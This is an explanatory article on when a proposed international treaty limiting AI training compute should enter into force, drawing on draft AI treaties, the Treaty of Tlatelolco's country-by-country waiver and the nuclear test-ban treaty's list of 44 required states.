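# When Should an International AI Compute Treaty Enter into Force: Waiting for Every Major Compute Holder or Letting Countries Start Alone

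## What is a conditional entry-into-force clause, and what do draft AI treaties say?

A conditional entry-into-force clause sets out what must happen before a treaty becomes binding, and is usually one of the treaty's last articles. Conditions range from ratification by any two states to ratification by every state on a list. Treaties on nuclear testing, climate and the Antarctic all have such clauses, but they differ a good deal in how many countries can delay entry into force.

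The treaty would limit the computing power, or "compute", that companies and governments may use to train frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. No such treaty exists, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals as being at a conceptual or early negotiating stage. Researchers have written several drafts since 2023. Anyone who wanted to turn one into law would have to settle its entry-into-force clause fairly soon, because only a few countries, the major compute holders, have enough AI chips to train frontier models (the exact test for a major holder is in dispute). If the treaty waits for all of them to join, any one of them can block it, but if it starts without some of them, it may restrict its members while the others continue training. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free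 zone, offers a way to avoid the first problem. It set demanding conditions for entry into force but let each state waive them for itself.

### From signature to entry into force

Negotiating states first adopt a treaty's text, and their representatives then sign it. For most major treaties, signing does not yet bind a state. The state must also ratify the treaty, which means giving its formal consent after completing its domestic procedures (in the United States, a two-thirds vote of the Senate). The government sends a document recording its consent to a depositary, often the UN Secretary-General, who counts the ratifications. Entry into force is the moment the treaty starts to bind, either in general or for one state, and it may come years after the first ratification. A state for which the treaty is not in force is a non-party, even if it has signed the treaty.

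The general rules are in Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969. A treaty enters into force in the manner and on the date that its text provides or that the negotiating states agree. Without such a provision or agreement, it enters into force once every negotiating state, meaning every state that took part in drawing up and adopting the text, has consented to be bound. A state that consents after the treaty has entered into force joins on the date of its consent, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Clauses on ratification, entry into force and the depositary's job apply from the day the negotiators adopt the text, because they have to operate before the rest of the treaty does. The Convention itself required 35 ratifications and did not enter into force until 1980. The United States signed it but never ratified it.

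If a draft AI treaty has no entry-into-force clause, the default rule in Article 24(2) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is that every negotiating state must consent to be bound before the treaty takes effect, which is one of the strictest conditions a treaty can have.

Even before a treaty enters into force, Article 18 of the same convention requires a state that has signed it to refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose, until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified has the same duty, provided that entry into force is "not unduly delayed". It is unclear how far this duty would reach for an AI limit. Moving chips to a secret site after signing looks like a breach, but training one more large model before the limit starts may well not be. States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force,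 which gives them a firmer legal basis than Article 18 does.

### Kinds of entry condition

The simplest condition is a number of states that must join, such as the Vienna Convention's 35. This is easy to check and hard for any one country to block, but it counts Nauru and the United States equally. Writers on treaty design use the term "minimum participation threshold" for the number or share of states that must join before the treaty binds anyone.

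Drafters can name the states that must ratify a treaty before it enters into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 lists 44 states in an annex, and all 44 must ratify. Any of them can therefore become a holdout, a state that withholds a ratification the treaty needs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 used a milder version, which required ratification by the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and any forty other signatories. This is a core-group condition, in which a few indispensable states must be in and the rest can join later.

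A third approach counts a share of the activity that the treaty regulates. To enter into force, the Paris Agreement of 2015 needed 55 parties that together produced at least 55 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. This rule gives big emitters more weight without naming them. A compute treaty could similarly require states that together hold, say, 90 percent of the world's AI chips, but that share is hard to measure. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of some 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. That last group holds about a sixth of the total, which is enough to decide whether states have met a 90 percent condition.

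Some treaties enter into force only after every signatory has ratified them, as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 did with its twelve signatories. This rule suits a small, fixed group. In a treaty open to all countries, each new signature adds a possible veto, because even a supportive government can delay the treaty for the others if it signs but never ratifies.

The waiver differs in that it is added to another condition. A state using it declares that it will be bound without waiting for some or all of the entry conditions to be met. This results in national activation, meaning the treaty enters into force for that state while the conditions remain unmet for others.

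Most clauses also add a delay after states have met the condition, such as 30 days in the Paris Agreement and 180 in the test-ban treaty. This gives governments time to get inspectors and paperwork ready. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models around seven months ahead of the nearest Chinese ones, so a 180-day delay in an AI treaty would last almost as long as that lead.

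### What the drafts would limit

The drafts limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This total is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip's speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants a halt to the development of AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task, wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper gives the example of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, the chips do about 10^15 operations a second each, or 1.6 × 10^16 together. At that rate, they take roughly a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach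 10^24. A data centre with 100,000 of the same chips reaches 10^24 in under three hours.

Policymakers have already set a few thresholds for training compute, measured in FLOP, to pick out models for closer scrutiny. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a Biden administration order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals and found that they generally set lower thresholds, from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and that some also ban models above an upper limit. Tolga Bilge's proposed Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would reserve models above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit any above 2.5 × 10^25. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial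 Intelligence (2023) would regulate development above 10^21 FLOP and prohibit it above 10^24.

The draft by Scher and colleagues has the same ceiling, 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors must approve each training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it begins. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to "post-training", the further training of a finished model. These limits are strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

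Two drafts can use the same number but set different limits, depending on how they count FLOP. Miotti and Wasil define a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but modern training mostly uses shorter formats, so a literal reading could exclude most of a training run. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher. FLOP is also an imperfect proxy for danger, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same amount of compute.

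A major advantage of a compute limit is that compliance can be checked. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which come from a very narrow supply chain. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could in principle follow every new chip from the factory to the data centre. Chips already in circulation are harder to track. Satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail if the amount of compute that matters keeps shrinking.

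The tools for monitoring what a chip does are also immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained among the mechanisms that do not yet exist at the necessary standard. As a fallback, the draft by Scher and colleagues keeps inspectors on site and requires operators to switch off any hardware whose activity the inspectors cannot verify. A treaty could therefore start before the technology is ready, but at considerable cost to chip owners.

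The start clause affects how often inspectors must search for hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track all new production, they need to search only once, when the agreement begins. But if countries join one by one, inspectors must search again for each newcomer's existing chips. Tracking production also requires cooperation from the places that make chips and chipmaking machines, some of which own few chips.

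### How the existing texts start

Governments have concluded one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature at Vilnius in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark* reported that the treaty enters into force three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members. No single state can block this, and the three members could be Andorra, Iceland and San Marino, all early signatories.

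In October 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still described the convention as binding on ratification and needing five ratifications to enter into force. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls it the only binding international treaty on AI, but "binding" there describes the type of instrument, and such a treaty binds nobody until it enters into force. The convention does not limit compute or set a threshold for frontier models. It obliges states to put general principles into domestic law. Requiring only five ratifications was easy to accept because no party gives up much by going first.

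Miotti and Wasil chose an even lighter condition for a far more demanding treaty. It would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it. States that joined later would be bound 30 days after depositing their own instruments. Two countries with no large data centres could bring the treaty into force, and it would then bind only them and change nothing about frontier AI. This is close to national activation, except that the first country has to find one partner. The draft also calls for a conference of the parties one year after entry into force to review the level of the ban. If the United States or China had not joined by then, the early joiners would hold that first review without that country.

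Several provisions in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty depend on the date it enters into force. Within 120 days of that date, each party must locate every cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s, move it into declared facilities and submit a register of its holdings. A review conference follows after three years. The date also determines which training limit applies to a model. Any further training of an AI created before entry into force counts as post-training, which has the lower cap of 10^23, but the older models themselves stay legal to run. Developers who expected the treaty would therefore have a reason to finish large models just before it took effect, and a long wait for ratifications would give them plenty of time to do so. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that were already above 10^24 in mid-2025.

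Yet none of the draft's fifteen articles specifies when it would enter into force. The draft may just be unfinished, since it is presented as an illustration for governments to negotiate over. As written, it would fall under the default rule in Article 24 of the Vienna Convention and enter into force only once every negotiating state had consented to be bound. That would require two ratifications if only the United States and China negotiated it, but could require well over a hundred if they took it to a UN conference.

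The rest of the draft points to the smaller number. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the agreement and makes active decisions by consensus. The Council appoints the head of the technical body, approves inspections of suspect sites and pays the regular budget. Every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. None of this works without both countries, so the draft effectively has a core-group condition, although it doesn't call it one.

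*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier relative of this text, was published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. It has the same FLOP limits and 120-day deadlines, and it also doesn't define entry into force. But its council is designed differently, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. A quorum is two-thirds, or ten members, so on paper the elected members could meet and vote without any permanent member present. The treaty could therefore start, and its council could function, without the United States or China, though it might not achieve anything.

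Scher and colleagues also sketch what they call a hypothetical path to entry into force. The United States and China first issue a joint declaration and begin sharing information. They then notify each other of large training runs, test verification methods together, and put the full agreement into effect only in the fourth stage. Before entry into force, states should already be tracking clusters of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents. Monitoring then covers all clusters above 10,000 from the first day and all those above 1,000 by the tenth. The smallest clusters get two years, which does not match the 120 days in the draft's own Article V. To meet this schedule, governments need to know the start date in advance. Under a conditional clause, the date depends on when the last necessary parliament votes, so governments would have to rely heavily on the delay between the final ratification and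 the start to prepare.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti, Bilge and two co-authors, also proceeds in stages. The first phase includes a twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful models, and the later phases cover the wider international system.

Finke, writing about how such an agreement should end, assumes that the members of NATO and China, 33 countries in all, have signed, and that some states with a smaller but real capacity for frontier AI have not. Finke does not explain what brought the signatories in. Because capable states remain outside, Finke recommends that a party be able to withdraw on four months' notice, so that it can respond if an outsider starts building the data centres it needs to catch up. Scher and colleagues, whose plan relies on bringing in or holding back nearly every country, recommend twelve months.

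Finke also suggests that if an outsider catches up, that might count as a "fundamental change of circumstances", which can justify leaving a treaty under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. That argument looks weak for a treaty that deliberately starts early. Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and countries that go ahead without a capable rival can hardly claim that they did not foresee its progress. They would do better to write the withdrawal terms they want into the treaty.

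The entry-into-force clause for a compute treaty has yet to be written. The treaty could bind no country until every major compute holder has ratified, or it could let each country waive that condition and bring the limit into force for itself, with no assurance that a rival will ever follow.

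## How did the Treaty of Tlatelolco start country by country?

Governments in Latin America and the Caribbean negotiated the Treaty of Tlatelolco in Mexico City from 1965 and opened it for signature there on 14 February 1967. Its parties may not test, make or acquire nuclear weapons, or let another country keep them on their territory. All 33 states in the region now belong to the treaty, but it took effect for them separately, over 35 years, because each could waive the conditions for entry into force for itself.

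### The clause, paragraph by paragraph

The clause is Article 28 of the *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1967). Amendments in the early 1990s renumbered it as Article 29, so it has that number in later copies such as OPANAL's *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (2002). OPANAL is the agency that supervises the treaty.

Under paragraph 1, the treaty does not enter into force, even among states that have ratified it, until four conditions are met. First, every eligible state in the region must have ratified the treaty, counting only states that existed on the day it opened for signature and whose territory was not in dispute between a Latin American country and an outside power. The rule on disputes at first kept Guyana and Belize out. Second, every outside state with territories in the zone (the United States, the United Kingdom,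 France and the Netherlands) must have ratified Protocol I, an annex in which it agrees to apply the ban there. Third, every nuclear power must have ratified Protocol II, a promise to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's parties. Fourth, states must have concluded safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material does not end up in weapons.

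Short accounts usually mention only one of the four conditions in paragraph 1. Some list only the safeguards agreements, while the online summary *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)* lists only ratification by all eligible states. Leaving out the protocols makes paragraph 1 look less strict than it is, because they gave a veto to governments that could not join the treaty, including those of China and the Soviet Union. Nearly thirty governments had to act before the treaty could start under paragraph 1.

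Paragraph 2 then gives every signatory an "imprescriptible right", one that does not lapse, to waive these conditions "wholly or in part" when it ratifies or at any time afterwards. If a state waives them all, the treaty enters into force for it on the day it deposits its declaration of waiver. Otherwise, the treaty enters into force for it once the remaining conditions are met.

Guyana waived the treaty's conditions for entry into force in two steps. According to Tractatenblad's *Verdrag tot verbod van kernwapens in Latijns-Amerika* (1998), an entry in the official Dutch treaty series, Guyana waived the conditions on the two protocols and the safeguards agreements in May 1996 but kept the condition that every eligible state ratify. By then Cuba's was the only missing ratification that still counted, so on the wording of paragraph 2 Guyana was waiting only for Cuba. It waived that condition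 too in May 1997. A partial waiver therefore lets a government choose which states to wait for.

Under paragraph 3, once eleven states had brought the treaty into force by waiver, Mexico, as depositary, had to call them together to set up OPANAL, the treaty's agency. The ban itself did not depend on reaching eleven states.

Paragraph 4 protects states that chose to wait. After the treaty is in force for the whole zone, a new nuclear power may emerge that has not ratified Protocol II. Only a state that ratified the treaty without waiving the Protocol II condition can then ask for suspension, and the treaty stops operating for that state until the new power ratifies the protocol. The Soviet Union became the last of the five recognised nuclear powers to ratify Protocol II in January 1979. The condition was then met, so a state joining later could have kept it, along with the right to suspend,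 without delaying the treaty's start. Guyana waived the condition anyway. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, was the kind of event the paragraph describes, but the chronology in *Tlatelolco Treaty*, a reference page by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists no suspension.

States where the treaty was already in force still had some reason to want the remaining conditions met, because Article 4 would then extend the ban from the parties' territories to a large area of the Atlantic and Pacific. This benefit was limited because France and the Soviet Union both rejected the wider zone in declarations attached to their protocols.

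The exit rules also favour early starters. Under Article 30, a state that believes circumstances threaten its supreme interests or the peace and security of a party can leave the treaty three months after giving notice. A transitional article at the end of the text lets a state revoke its waiver by the same procedure, but with effect on the day it delivers the notice. A state that had started by waiver could therefore stop at once while the four conditions were unmet. Once they are all met, revoking a waiver should make no difference, because the treaty then applies under paragraph 1 anyway.

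### How the negotiators reached the compromise

The fullest account comes from Alfonso García Robles, the Mexican diplomat who chaired the talks and shared the 1982 Nobel Peace Prize. Looking back on the talks twenty years later in *La esencia del Tratado de la Proscripción de las Armas Nucleares*, he named entry into force as the main problem the negotiators had to solve.

García Robles (1967) writes in *El Tratado de Tlatelolco* that two camps formed when the Preparatory Commission first discussed entry into force in April 1966. One camp, which included Mexico from the start, wanted the treaty to bind each state from the day that state deposited its ratification. It wanted the agency to begin work after eleven ratifications, because eleven was a majority of the commission's 21 members. The other camp wanted the treaty to stay out of force until the four conditions were met, even if all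 21 members had signed and ratified.

García Robles had already warned the commission, in September 1965, against giving a veto to any state, large or small, nuclear or not. He does not give the other camp's reasons, but they probably feared that a government that gave up nuclear weapons early would have no assurance that its neighbours would do the same, or that a nuclear power would not station missiles on a nearby island (the Cuban missile crisis was less than four years old). Neither camp gave way, and on 3 May 1966 the commission adopted a draft that included both versions of the article.

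Later accounts often describe this as a quarrel between Mexico and Brazil. García Robles names Mexico but none of the states on the other side. He records that Brazil and Colombia submitted a joint draft treaty soon after the session opened, but the draft is weak evidence by itself, because Colombia waived all the conditions a month after ratifying. Brazil's later conduct does fit these accounts, since it ratified in January 1968 and then withheld its waiver for 26 years. Still, Brazil was not hostile to the idea of a zone. Its president was one of five who had proposed the ban in April 1963, a year before the Brazilian army took power.

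The commission met for a single day in August 1966, then postponed its debates for five months. Delegates kept talking informally at the UN General Assembly in New York, where they came to see that the clause should not impose the treaty on any state or let any state block it for the others. The commission's Coordinating Committee, which included García Robles and the Brazilian ambassador José Sette Câmara, wrote the compromise on 27 and 28 December. The committee correctly thought that every government could accept it without giving up its position. The conditions remained the default, but states that did not want them could start without them.

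The December text was simpler than the one delegates signed in February. It had only two conditions: that all eligible states ratify the treaty and that the nuclear powers ratify a single protocol. It left open whether setting up the agency would take five, seven, nine or eleven states, and it had no paragraph on suspension. So the camp that favoured waiting won several additions after the two sides had agreed on the waiver. Mexico's side probably had little reason to refuse them, because each extra condition would delay only the states that chose not to waive it.

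The committee also warned that the next session looked like Latin America's last chance to be the first in the world with such a treaty. The commission approved the text unanimously on 12 February 1967.

### Who waived, and when

Most of the dates below come from status tables in two OPANAL documents, *Memorandum from the General Secretariat* (1995) and *Status del Tratado de Tlatelolco, sus protocolos adicionales y sus enmiendas* (1996). The 1997 waivers come from the Dutch treaty series, and the date for Cuba comes from NTI.

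| Order | State | Ratified | Waived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mexico | 20 Sep 1967 | same day |
| 2 | El Salvador | 22 Apr 1968 | same day |
| 3 | Dominican Republic | 14 Jun 1968 | same day |
| 4 | Uruguay | 20 Aug 1968 | same day |
| 5 | Honduras | 23 Sep 1968 | same day |
| 6 | Nicaragua | 24 Oct 1968 | same day |
| 7 | Ecuador | 11 Feb 1969 | same day |
| 8 | Bolivia | 18 Feb 1969 | same day |
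| 9 | Peru | 4 Mar 1969 | same day |
| 10 | Paraguay | 19 Mar 1969 | same day |
| 11 | Barbados | 25 Apr 1969 | same day |
| 12 | Haiti | 23 May 1969 | same day |
| 13 | Jamaica | 26 Jun 1969 | same day |
| 14 | Costa Rica | 25 Aug 1969 | same day |
| 15 | Guatemala | 6 Feb 1970 | same day |
| 16 | Venezuela | 23 Mar 1970 | same day |
| 17 | Panama | 11 Jun 1971 | same day |
| 18 | Colombia | 4 Aug 1972 | 6 Sep 1972 |
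| 19 | Grenada | 20 Jun 1975 | same day |
| 20 | Trinidad and Tobago | 3 Dec 1970 | 27 Jun 1975 |
| 21 | Bahamas | 26 Apr 1977 | same day |
| 22 | Suriname | 10 Jun 1977 | same day |
| 23 | Antigua and Barbuda | 11 Oct 1983 | same day |
| 24 | Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 14 Feb 1992 | 11 May 1992 |
| 25 | Dominica | 4 Jun 1993 | 25 Aug 1993 |
| 26= | Argentina | 18 Jan 1994 | same day |
| 26= | Chile | 9 Oct 1974 | 18 Jan 1994 |
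| 28 | Brazil | 29 Jan 1968 | 30 May 1994 |
| 29 | Belize | 9 Nov 1994 | same day |
| 30 | Saint Lucia | 2 Jun 1995 | same day |
| 31 | Saint Kitts and Nevis | 18 Apr 1995 | 14 Feb 1997 |
| 32 | Guyana | 16 Jan 1995 | 6 May 1996 (part), 24 May 1997 (rest) |
| 33 | Cuba | 23 Oct 2002 | in force the same day |

The table shows why reference works disagree about when the treaty began. Mexico waived the conditions in September 1967, but it owed obligations to no other party until El Salvador did the same on 22 April 1968. Copies of the original text give that day as the treaty's entry into force. NTI gives 25 April 1969, when Barbados became the eleventh state to waive and paragraph 3 required Mexico to convene the agency's first members. The 1968 date is better supported, because paragraph 3 refers to the treaty as having already entered into force for eleven states. The eleventh waiver therefore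 started the agency after the ban was already in effect.

The Dutch series conflicts with this count because it dates Paraguay's ratification to 11 June 1971. That would make Haiti the eleventh state and leave the April 1969 date unexplained. OPANAL's tables give 11 June 1971 for Panama, so the Dutch entry looks like a copying mistake.

The treaty entered into force 14 months after it opened for signature because states could waive the conditions in paragraph 1. Without the waiver, it would have taken at least 35 years, assuming governments otherwise acted on the same dates. The five internationally recognised nuclear powers finished ratifying Protocol II in January 1979, France's ratification completed Protocol I in August 1992, and Cuba became the last country in the region to ratify the treaty in October 2002. A strict reader could argue that the conditions are still unmet, because paragraph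 1 requires ratification of Protocol II by "all powers possessing nuclear weapons", and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not ratified it. OPANAL counts only the five recognised powers, and the question hardly matters for states that waived the condition.

Most of the states that started early were bound by the treaty for years before they had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. A state that waives the safeguards condition must still negotiate this agreement under Article 13. It must open talks within 180 days of ratifying, and the agreement must enter into force within a further 18 months, barring unforeseen circumstances. Of the first eleven states, only Mexico met this timetable, according to the dates in OPANAL's memorandum. Bolivia was the next quickest and took five and a half years. El Salvador took seven years, Peru and Paraguay took about ten, and Barbados still had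 no agreement in January 1995, nearly 26 years after its waiver. The delay probably did little harm, because the region's two most advanced nuclear programmes were in Argentina and Brazil, which had not yet joined. Early starters in a compute treaty might have more to inspect.

### How the last large states joined

By the treaty's twentieth anniversary in 1987, 26 states had signed it and 25 had ratified, but it bound only 23. *El Tratado de Tlatelolco, 20 años después*, which Antonio Stempel Paris wrote from inside the agency, divided the region's states into those that had not signed, those that had only signed, those that had ratified without a waiver, and those that had ratified and waived. Argentina had only signed, while Brazil and Chile had ratified without a waiver. Brazil was the second country to ratify, three months before El Salvador, but it then spent 26 years outside the treaty.

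Stempel Paris argued that Article 18 of the Vienna Convention barred these three states from building or receiving nuclear weapons in the meantime, because they had signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco. But they did not have to report to the agency or accept inspections under the treaty, and inspections were its most important part for countries with large civilian nuclear programmes.

The agency's members amended the treaty three times between 1990 and 1992. The first amendment only added "and the Caribbean" to the name, and the second opened the treaty to Belize and Guyana. The third, in August 1992, changed the inspection rules. Originally, any party that suspected another of cheating could have the agency's council send inspectors, who had access to all relevant places and information. The council then had to send their report to all the parties. After the amendment, only the IAEA could carry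 out these inspections, and nobody could pass on a state's reports to outsiders without its consent. The memorandum describes this as protecting the parties' "strategic secrets". Argentina, Brazil and Chile signed the amendment the day it was adopted.

Argentina and Chile finished joining on 18 January 1994, and Brazil waived the conditions on 30 May. Each country ratified all three amendments the day it joined, which supports OPANAL's statement that the amendments made it possible for them to join.

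The amendments also took effect country by country, because Article 29 of the original text applies the same entry conditions to them. The United Nations treaty register shows that the 1990 amendment took effect for each state on the day it deposited its ratification. In January 1995, the fully amended treaty applied to only five states (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Suriname), while the other parties were still bound by some or all of the old wording. Members of the same treaty therefore had different inspection rules, which is a drawback of letting each state start separately.

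Cuba signed in March 1995. In an attached declaration, it complained of American hostility and of the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay, and said that ships carrying nuclear weapons passed through the base. It added that whether it stayed in the treaty would in future depend on a solution to the problem of the base. Cuba ratified on 23 October 2002, nine days after telling the UN General Assembly that it would do so and would also join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

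### Did the waiver bring them in?

The option to start early made it legally possible for Argentina, Brazil and Chile to join in 1994. Cuba had not ratified and several small states had no safeguards agreement, so the three could become parties only by waiving the treaty's requirements on ratification and safeguards. It is much harder to show that the early start persuaded them to join.

The waiver had been available on the same terms since 1967, so it cannot explain why three governments used it in 1994 rather than in 1974. Growing membership does not seem to have drawn them in either. The treaty had 17 parties by mid-1971 and 22 by mid-1977, but Brazil and Chile still did not deposit a declaration, the only step they had left.

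The nuclear powers' promise in Protocol II not to use nuclear weapons covers only states for which the treaty is in force. From 1971, Mexico therefore had a formal American promise that Brazil lacked. All five powers had made the promise by January 1979, but it was probably not a strong inducement, since Brazil went without it for another fifteen years.

A change of government is a more promising explanation. Civilians replaced military rulers in Argentina in 1983, Brazil in 1985 and Chile in 1990, and Stempel Paris already saw the political changes in Argentina and Brazil as favourable to full membership. All three countries became full members after these changes, but Argentina took ten years and Brazil nine. Argentina also had an elected government from 1973 to 1976, which did not ratify, and Chile's military government ratified in 1974, a year after its coup. Civilian rule probably made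 entry easier but was not enough to bring it about.

The inspection arrangement between Argentina and Brazil fits the dates better. Their presidents began a nuclear rapprochement at Foz do Iguaçu in 1985, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency, ABACC, to account for and inspect the nuclear material in both. Before joining Tlatelolco, both also signed a four-way safeguards agreement with ABACC and the IAEA that covered all their nuclear activities. Each country could now check on its main rival. Stempel Paris had written in 1987 that states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty had trouble agreeing safeguards with the IAEA, and the four-way agreement solved that problem for both countries. After that, Tlatelolco required little that they had not already accepted.

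The order of events in 1994 also suggests that the large states waited for each other, although the treaty no longer required them to. Chile had left its ratification incomplete for 19 years and finished it on the day Argentina joined. The four-way agreement took effect on 4 March, and Brazil waived the treaty's conditions for entry into force twelve weeks later.

The early start may also have helped indirectly. Only parties can vote on amendments, so without the waiver no conference could have adopted the 1992 inspection rules, though the signatories could no doubt have negotiated a new protocol instead. The early start may also have brought in the outside powers. All nine ratifications of the two protocols came after April 1968, when there were already parties to protect, and a nuclear power would have had less reason to make promises under a treaty that bound nobody. Mexico had used the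 waiver to start before anyone else, but Brazil used it to avoid waiting for Cuba once it had most of what it wanted. Both protocols were fully ratified by August 1992, so when Brazil finally waived the remaining conditions, it gave up only Cuba's ratification and some outstanding safeguards agreements.

So a waiver can keep a treaty operating until rivals are ready to join, but it did not make Argentina and Brazil ready. They first had to agree, outside the treaty, to inspect each other.

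Neither civilian rule nor ABACC explains why Cuba joined in 2002, since it had the same government as in 1967 and no part in the rivalry between Argentina and Brazil. It may have wanted to end its isolation as the only country in the region outside the zone, but its 1995 declaration raised a dispute with the United States that joining did not settle. Cuba remains a party even though the United States still has its base at Guantánamo Bay.

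## What happened when treaties waited for their most important states?

The diplomats who negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996 considered and rejected the Tlatelolco waiver. They required 44 named states to ratify the treaty, and thirty years later it is still not in force. Two other treaties also needed particular countries. The Kyoto Protocol took seven years to enter into force, and a tax convention drafted at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, has never opened for signature. But the Washington Naval Treaty, the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement also waited for important states, and each was in force within about eighteen months.

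### The test-ban treaty and its list of 44

The test-ban treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty* (2026) explains that the treaty's entry into force depends on Annex 2. The annex lists the 44 states that were participating members of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, on 18 June 1996 and that had nuclear power or research reactors according to the IAEA.

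Hardly anyone at the Geneva talks cared about most of the 44 states on the list. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history by a campaigner who followed the talks throughout, traces the list to an argument about eight states. These were the five recognised nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear programmes and had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Nearly all other states had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. China, Russia and the United Kingdom wanted the treaty to bind all eight from the start. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that a simple count of ratifications could not guarantee that any of the countries that mattered would join.

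Most other delegations preferred a looser rule. Sweden's 1993 draft required 40 states, including the five nuclear powers, while Australia suggested any 60 and Japan any 30. The United States wanted the five nuclear powers included but did not insist on the other three.

In March 1996 the British delegation suggested a formula that covered only the five recognised nuclear powers and India, Israel and Pakistan. Japan and South Africa feared that listing those three beside the recognised powers would make their weapons look legitimate. Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, would accept being one of forty states named but not one of eight. So the drafters looked for a neutral criterion that would still include all eight. The chairman, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, first tried the 37 states due to host certain monitoring stations. India responded by withdrawing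 its stations from the network on 26 June. Two days later Ramaker switched to the reactor criterion, which produced the list of 44 states.

Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing today. Three of the nine holdouts (Egypt, Iran and North Korea) were never among the eight, and they have a veto only because the drafters did not want to name those eight openly.

India objected to more than the clause. In January 1996 it proposed that the treaty should not start until all parties had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. It argued that a test ban without a timetable for disarmament would preserve the existing nuclear powers' lead. India knew that the five would never accept a timetable. On 20 June its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the conference that India could not subscribe to the treaty in its present form and would not accept any wording that affected its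 sovereign right to stay out. In July she warned that anyone who insisted on putting India on the list did not want the treaty to enter into force.

On 8 August India proposed letting the treaty enter into force after any 65 ratifications. India would presumably have stayed outside, but the others could have gone ahead. The conference did not take up the proposal, and India then blocked the consensus needed to adopt the text. Supporters instead took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

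### Why the negotiators rejected a waiver

Mexico had suggested borrowing from Tlatelolco, and Australia proposed a list of essential states that had to ratify first, though any ratifying state could waive that requirement for itself. According to Johnson, delegations objected that no other treaty had done this. Their more serious objection was that a handful of early starters could not easily run the new worldwide monitoring network and inspections that the test ban needed, whereas Tlatelolco could rely on the IAEA's inspectors. Australia replied that early starters could rely on national monitoring in the meantime. Some non-aligned states thought this defeated the purpose of a multilateral treaty, and the proposal soon failed.

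That objection would carry some weight against a compute treaty that depends on a new international inspectorate, but less if the countries that started early could inspect each other, as Argentina and Brazil did.

Other delegations proposed ways to start the treaty without every listed state. The United States suggested that if the treaty had not entered into force after two years, the states that had ratified could hold a conference and waive the missing names, provided the five nuclear powers had joined. Mexico called this "multi-hostage taking". Iran proposed requiring only 65 of the 68 states on an IAEA list, so that any three could stay out without stopping the rest. Austria wanted to let ratifying states apply the treaty provisionally, but American officials doubted that anyone could demand an inspection under a treaty without full legal force.

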